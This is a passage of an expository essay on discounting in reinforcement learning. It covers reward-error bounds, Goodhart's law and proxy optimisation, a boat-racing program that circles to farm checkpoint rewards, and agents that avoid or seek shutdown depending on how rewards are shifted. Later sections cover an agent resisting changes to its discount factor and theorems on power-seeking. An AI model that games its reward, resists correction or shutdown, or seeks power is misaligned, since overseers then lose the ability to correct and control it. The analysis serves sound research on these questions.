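One could restrict the Countable Sure Thing Principle to exclude gambles worth more than any of their possible outcomes. This removes the contradiction in Lin's preferences, but she still pays $50 for a trip she could have known would be useless. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the principle with finitely many possibilities are just as strong with infinitely many. Those reasons include avoiding plans that are certain to do worse than an available alternative, and not paying to avoid free information. Even so, they find preferences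 like Methuselah's reasonable, and they aren't sure whether to give up such preferences or the principle.

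## What discounting protects against and what it costs

If rewards are bounded, discounting limits the damage from mistakes in the objective by giving distant rewards very little weight. For the same reason, an agent may ignore the outcome its designer cares about most if that outcome is far in the future. Discounting can't keep an expected total finite when rewards have no upper limit.

### How much a wrong reward can cost

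Suppose an agent optimises an estimated reward that is never more than δ away from the true one. An error of δ at every step changes a policy's discounted total by δ/(1 − γ), and no other pattern of errors can change it by more. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses the same formula in matrix form to bound errors in estimated values. At worst, the errors make the chosen policy look better than it is by this amount and the best policy look worse by the same amount. The agent therefore loses at most

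2δ/(1 − γ)

For δ = 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.2 at γ = 0.9, 2 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.999. An agent can lose the full amount. If plan A yields 0.02 more reward per step than plan B, but the estimate is 0.01 too low for A and 0.01 too high for B, the two plans look equally good and the agent may pick B.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), and the maximum loss is 2% of that at every γ. An agent that maximises average reward also loses at most 0.02 per step. A low γ prevents a tiny persistent error from outweighing a large one-off loss.

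For example, suppose a plan loses 1,000 at the start and then seems to gain one millionth per step forever. Without discounting, the gains make up for the loss after a billion steps, and the plan stays ahead from then on. At γ = 0.999, the same gains are worth only 0.001, and they outweigh the loss only if 1 − γ is below one billionth. If the gain is an estimation error, the undiscounted agent loses 1,000 and gets nothing in return. Among plans with the same true average reward, an undiscounted search will pick one with an overestimated average, however much that plan loses at the start.

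The bound requires the error to stay below δ in every situation the agent could reach, which is hard to check. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compares several reward functions with the true one in a simulated maze. One, called Mirage, was almost identical to the true reward on data from a good policy, at a distance of 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for an agent trained on the true reward. A reward function learned by regression was much further from the true reward on the same data, at 0.034, yet an agent trained on it scored −5.5. Mirage's distance rose to about 0.40 on a wider mixture of situations, so the comparison data has to cover situations that a good policy would never visit.

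The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Doubling every reward changes each one a lot but leaves the best policy the same. The best policy also stays the same if we assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along any endless path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't change.

### Errors about what will happen

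Mistakes about the consequences of actions become more serious as γ rises. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of breaking for good, but the agent's model leaves out this risk.

| γ | Total the agent expects | True expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |

At γ = 0.999, the agent gets only half of what it expects, because it relies on about a thousand steps of uninterrupted work.

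An agent with a rough model may therefore do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer uses to judge the results. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their bound depends on how many policies could be optimal under some possible model of the environment. A lower planning factor leaves fewer such policies, so the agent is less likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. But if the factor is too low, the agent ignores rewards that matter. In their experiments, intermediate values worked best, and the best value rose as the model improved with more data. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern when an agent has better prior knowledge of how its environment works.

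Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regulariser, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting noise, to the quantity the algorithm minimises. In their experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the data, including its quantity. A designer can use a low γ this way as a planning tool without believing that later rewards matter less, and can raise it as the model improves.

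### The argument from Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this law in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their first premise is that a trained system never fully optimises its formal objective, because data, computing power and model size are limited. Their second is that the formal objective is only a proxy for what the system's developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.

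They then draw on theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-workers about what happens to the true value as a search selects for ever higher proxy scores. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare, both for the true value and for the error in the proxy. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, the expected true value falls without limit.

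The rarity of large errors matters when searching over many plans. If errors follow a normal distribution, the largest one among a thousand plans is about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the largest among a billion is about 6.1. Searching a million times as many plans less than doubles the largest error. But if the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x², the largest error typically grows with the square root of the number of plans, so the same increase makes it a thousand times larger. The search then selects plans almost entirely for their errors.

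Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't find the point where optimisation turns harmful, because they can't measure errors relative to a goal they can't write down. The researchers regard the harmful case as a plausible default and propose stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

This is a good reason for caution, but several steps in the argument are weaker than its conclusion. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Large errors also aren't enough by themselves to cause harm. If the errors are independent of the true value, a plan selected for its high proxy score has, on average, at least as high a true value as one picked at random. Optimisation can do worse than random choice only if large errors tend to accompany low true values. Maier and colleagues argue that they will, because a system sacrifices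 whatever its objective leaves out for small gains in the proxy. That is plausible when gains in the proxy use the same resources as the things left out, but it has to be argued for each objective and doesn't follow from large errors being common.

The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is also too strong for some problems. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimising an imperfect proxy often reduced the true reward beyond some point, and derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this. Any such guarantee needs a bound on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, because if the two could be opposites, even the first improvement in the proxy might do harm. Nobody has such a bound for human preferences in general. But if the breaking point is unknowable, developers also can't tell whether a proposed limit on optimisation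 comes before it.

Discounting helps with one part of this problem. If rewards are bounded and the weights are summable, the true total can't fall without limit, although it can still fall to the lowest possible value. But discounting changes what an agent searches for without changing how hard it searches. Maier and colleagues mention a program that was meant to win a boat race but circled endlessly to collect rewards at checkpoints. A lower γ would only give finishing less weight in such a program's objective.

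### When the alternative is to stop existing

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how endless plans compare, because every total changes by the same amount. But if some plans end, adding a constant can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step while it runs and receives no more rewards once it stops. Running forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so the agent should keep going. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, running forever is worth −0.5/(1 − γ), and the agent should stop at once.

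Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for a variant of AIXI that knows its true environment. They define death as the point at which the environment stops producing observations, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some alternative has a value above 0. If the rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0, the agent seeks death, because every alternative has a value below 0.

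Discounting doesn't help here. Martin and colleagues' proof works for general discount weights because it uses only the sign of the total. Weights that shrink faster also shrink the total, but they can't make a negative total positive.

When rewards are mixed, discounting can even create the problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step for ten steps, then 1 per step forever. If it can instead stop at the start and receive 0, it should carry on only if γ^10 is above 1/2, which requires γ above about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 stops, although its undiscounted total reward from carrying on would grow without bound.

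A designer can avoid the reversal by giving the state after death an explicit reward and adding the constant to that reward too. Every plan then lasts forever, so the constant changes every total by the same amount. But the designer still has to choose the reward for the state after death.

An agent cannot reliably use its own estimate of its risk of death in place of a discount factor. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its environment to be, and that its estimated risk of death on the path it is following approaches zero whatever the true risk is. If this estimate were its only reason to discount, AIXI would discount less and less.

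### Goals that discounting puts out of reach

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give a small example in which discounting makes a robot miss its goal. The robot starts at position 0 and wants to reach position 5. Each step from position x costs x + 1, so going straight to the goal costs

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15

and nothing afterwards. The robot can also keep trying to move backwards from position 0. This leaves it where it is, at a cost of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal is obviously better, since 15 is less than infinity.

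| γ | Discounted cost of reaching the goal | Discounted cost of circling at the start | Best discounted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.43 | 10 | circle forever |
| 0.95 | 13.11 | 20 | reach the goal |

The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.916. If the route had ten steps costing 1 to 10, the switch would happen at about 0.979, so a discount factor that works for one task can fail on a longer version of it. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a robot can reach its goal but can also follow a loop that avoids it, some choice of costs and discount factor makes the robot loop forever.

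They prefer to end the task at the goal and add up real costs, such as time or energy, without discounting. They also consider minimising the average cost of a task that repeats forever. In the example, suppose returning from the goal to the start takes a sixth step and earns a bonus b. The average cost per step of repeated trips is then (15 − b)/6, which is below the cost of circling only if b is above 9. In other problems, too large a bonus can make the robot take a shorter but higher-cost route to collect the bonus more often. With averages, somebody therefore has to tune the bonus instead of the discount factor.

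Raising γ doesn't always steadily improve the agent's policy. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the same policy can be best over several separate ranges of γ. For example, the reward stream 4, 0, 10 has a higher discounted total than 0, 13, 0 when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, but not in between. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.65 therefore makes the agent switch to the second stream, although the first has the higher undiscounted total. They also show that the policy with the highest average reward may be only a local maximum of the discounted total, so an algorithm that finds the discounted optimum will miss it.

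### Harm in the distant future

In *Robust longterm comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers damage that starts in 500 years and lasts for a billion years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all of that damage counts for at most e^(−5)/0.01, or about 0.67 years' worth of the same damage today. At 0.1%, it counts for about 607 years' worth, and without discounting, for a billion.

The rate here is pure time preference, with no allowance for risk or rising wealth. Ord reports that most philosophers think it should be zero, while economists often use a positive rate such as 1%. He therefore looks for comparisons that don't depend on it. Let u(t) be a typical person's quality of life at time t, n(t) the population, and d(t) any discount weight. If the total converges, the value of the future is

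V = ∫ d(t) × n(t) × u(t) dt

Suppose a risky technology would multiply quality of life by k at every future date, but humanity survives its development with probability s. If the status quo is worth V and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth s × k × V, so it is better than the status quo exactly when s × k is above 1. The discount weights and the population cancel out, as does any later risk of extinction that the technology doesn't change. Ord generalises this from the economist Charles Jones's model of the growth and dangers that advanced AI might bring.

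The result also holds for divergent totals. At any finite horizon, the gamble's expected running total is exactly s × k times the status quo's, so it is always larger if s × k is above 1.

Under this rule, a technology that made life ten times better would justify a risk of extinction of up to 90%. Ord finds this disconcerting, and notes that there may be much safer ways to get the same benefit, such as developing the technology more slowly. The discount rate matters again once delay is an option. Suppose quality of life is constant, and we can double it now at some risk or double it safely in ten years. Acting now is better only if the risk is below (1 − e^(−10ρ))/2. This threshold is about 4.8% at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only 0.5% at a rate of 0.1%.

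Ord's comparison, like the choice between running and stopping, also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If quality of life rises from 1 to 2, k is 2 and the rule permits a risk of up to 50%. If we add 1 to every value except that of extinction, quality of life rises from 2 to 3, k is 1.5, and the limit falls to about 33%. People who disagree about discounting can agree on the rule, but to apply it they also have to agree on how good life is compared with extinction. One commenter made the related objection that most AI catastrophes would leave somebody or something in control of the future, so their value might not be zero.

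### Should an artificial agent discount?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to giving an artificial agent any pure time preference. He accepts discounting for risk or for the return on other investments, but regards caring less about people because they live later as a form of discrimination. If the weight given to people shrinks by 5% for each year into the future, sparing one person from torture today counts for as much as sparing about 169 people a century from now.

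He also reports Carl Shulman's argument that such an agent would have an enormous incentive to attempt time travel. If weights shrink by 5% a year into the future, they grow at the same rate into the past, so saving one person in 1600 would be worth more than saving a billion people in 2008. The agent might then devote almost all its resources to a tiny chance of changing the past. The argument is a good test of whether people really hold such a preference, but a designer can block the incentive by starting the sum on the day the agent is switched on.

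The main defence of discounting is that the discount factor is part of what the agent values, so the agent wouldn't want to escape it. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps. It values the later reward at about 0.70, which is less than 1, so it has no reason to make itself more patient. This defence works only for time-consistent weights, because an agent with hyperbolic weights does have a reason to change itself.

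But stability doesn't make the discount factor right. If the designers later decide that γ = 0.9 was too low, the agent has the same reason to resist being made more patient. A discounting agent may also fail to do what people want, and they may then replace it with one that plans further ahead.

Some researchers have proposed limiting an agent's time frame instead, for example to a thousand years. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent would willingly destroy the galaxy if the explosion came a year after the cutoff. A fixed end date keeps the agent's preferences consistent, but the agent will use up whatever it has left as the date approaches, like the economy that saves nothing in its last year. If the thousand years always start from the present, the agent never reaches the end, but it can postpone a growing prize forever.

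A short time frame does make long schemes less attractive. Suppose a scheme gives up 1 unit of reward now and produces a steady gain per step that begins after 100 steps. To be worthwhile, the gain per step must be above about 0.0011 at γ = 0.999, but above about 3,765 at γ = 0.9. This may be an advantage for a mail robot, which doesn't need to plan far ahead.

Discounting is harder to accept for an agent whose decisions shape the long-term future. Suppose an agent spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light and the value it produces each year grows with the square of time. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 99% of its discounted total arrives in the first 841 years. By then it has travelled 841 light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. What happens beyond that distance hardly affects its choices, even though the value produced there would be far greater.

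### Discounting and power-seeking

Several theorems examine whether agents with many different goals would tend to seek power, and the discount factor plays a part in all of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best discounted total available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then, at every γ, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

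Turner and colleagues then rearrange a reward function by swapping which states get which rewards. If the options available from one state include a copy of all those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under at least half of these rearrangements. Under further conditions, an action that keeps more options open is also optimal at least as often as one that keeps fewer. These results hold at every discount factor. The broader result about shutdown, which needs much less symmetry in the environment, is for average reward. Average reward depends only on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is usually one of many places where it could stay.

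An example shows how much discounting changes this. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a corridor that leads to 99 rooms, and can stay forever in whichever room it picks. All rewards, including the reward for being shut down, are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Shutting down is then optimal with probability

0.5 − 0.49γ

Shutdown is optimal 1% of the time for an agent that maximises its average reward, 6% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 50% of the time at γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 is completely short-sighted, so it only compares shutdown with the corridor and ignores the rooms. Heavy discounting makes shutdown optimal more often, but in this example never more than half the time.

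The discount factor γ also affects which kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents with a low γ may tend to gather short-term power, while Blackwell optimal policies may tend to gather long-term power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they haven't proved it.

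In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He first objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent that already had that aim harder to stop, but it isn't evidence that agents will have it. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it to help people.

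Thorstad's second objection is that if the theorems described real agents, the danger would be easy to remove. A designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 9,900 states in the corridor example, there would be about a 99% chance that the best state to stay in was one of them, so most average-reward agents would go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that we can't predict what such an agent would do by counting states, and the argument about shutdown relies on counting states.

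Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes gives a preference for robbing her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. An agent's training makes some reward functions far more likely than others.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this last objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Lowering γ wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both the theorems about keeping options open and Thorstad's objections to them apply at every discount factor. The answer depends on which rewards training produces, and the theorems don't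 model training.
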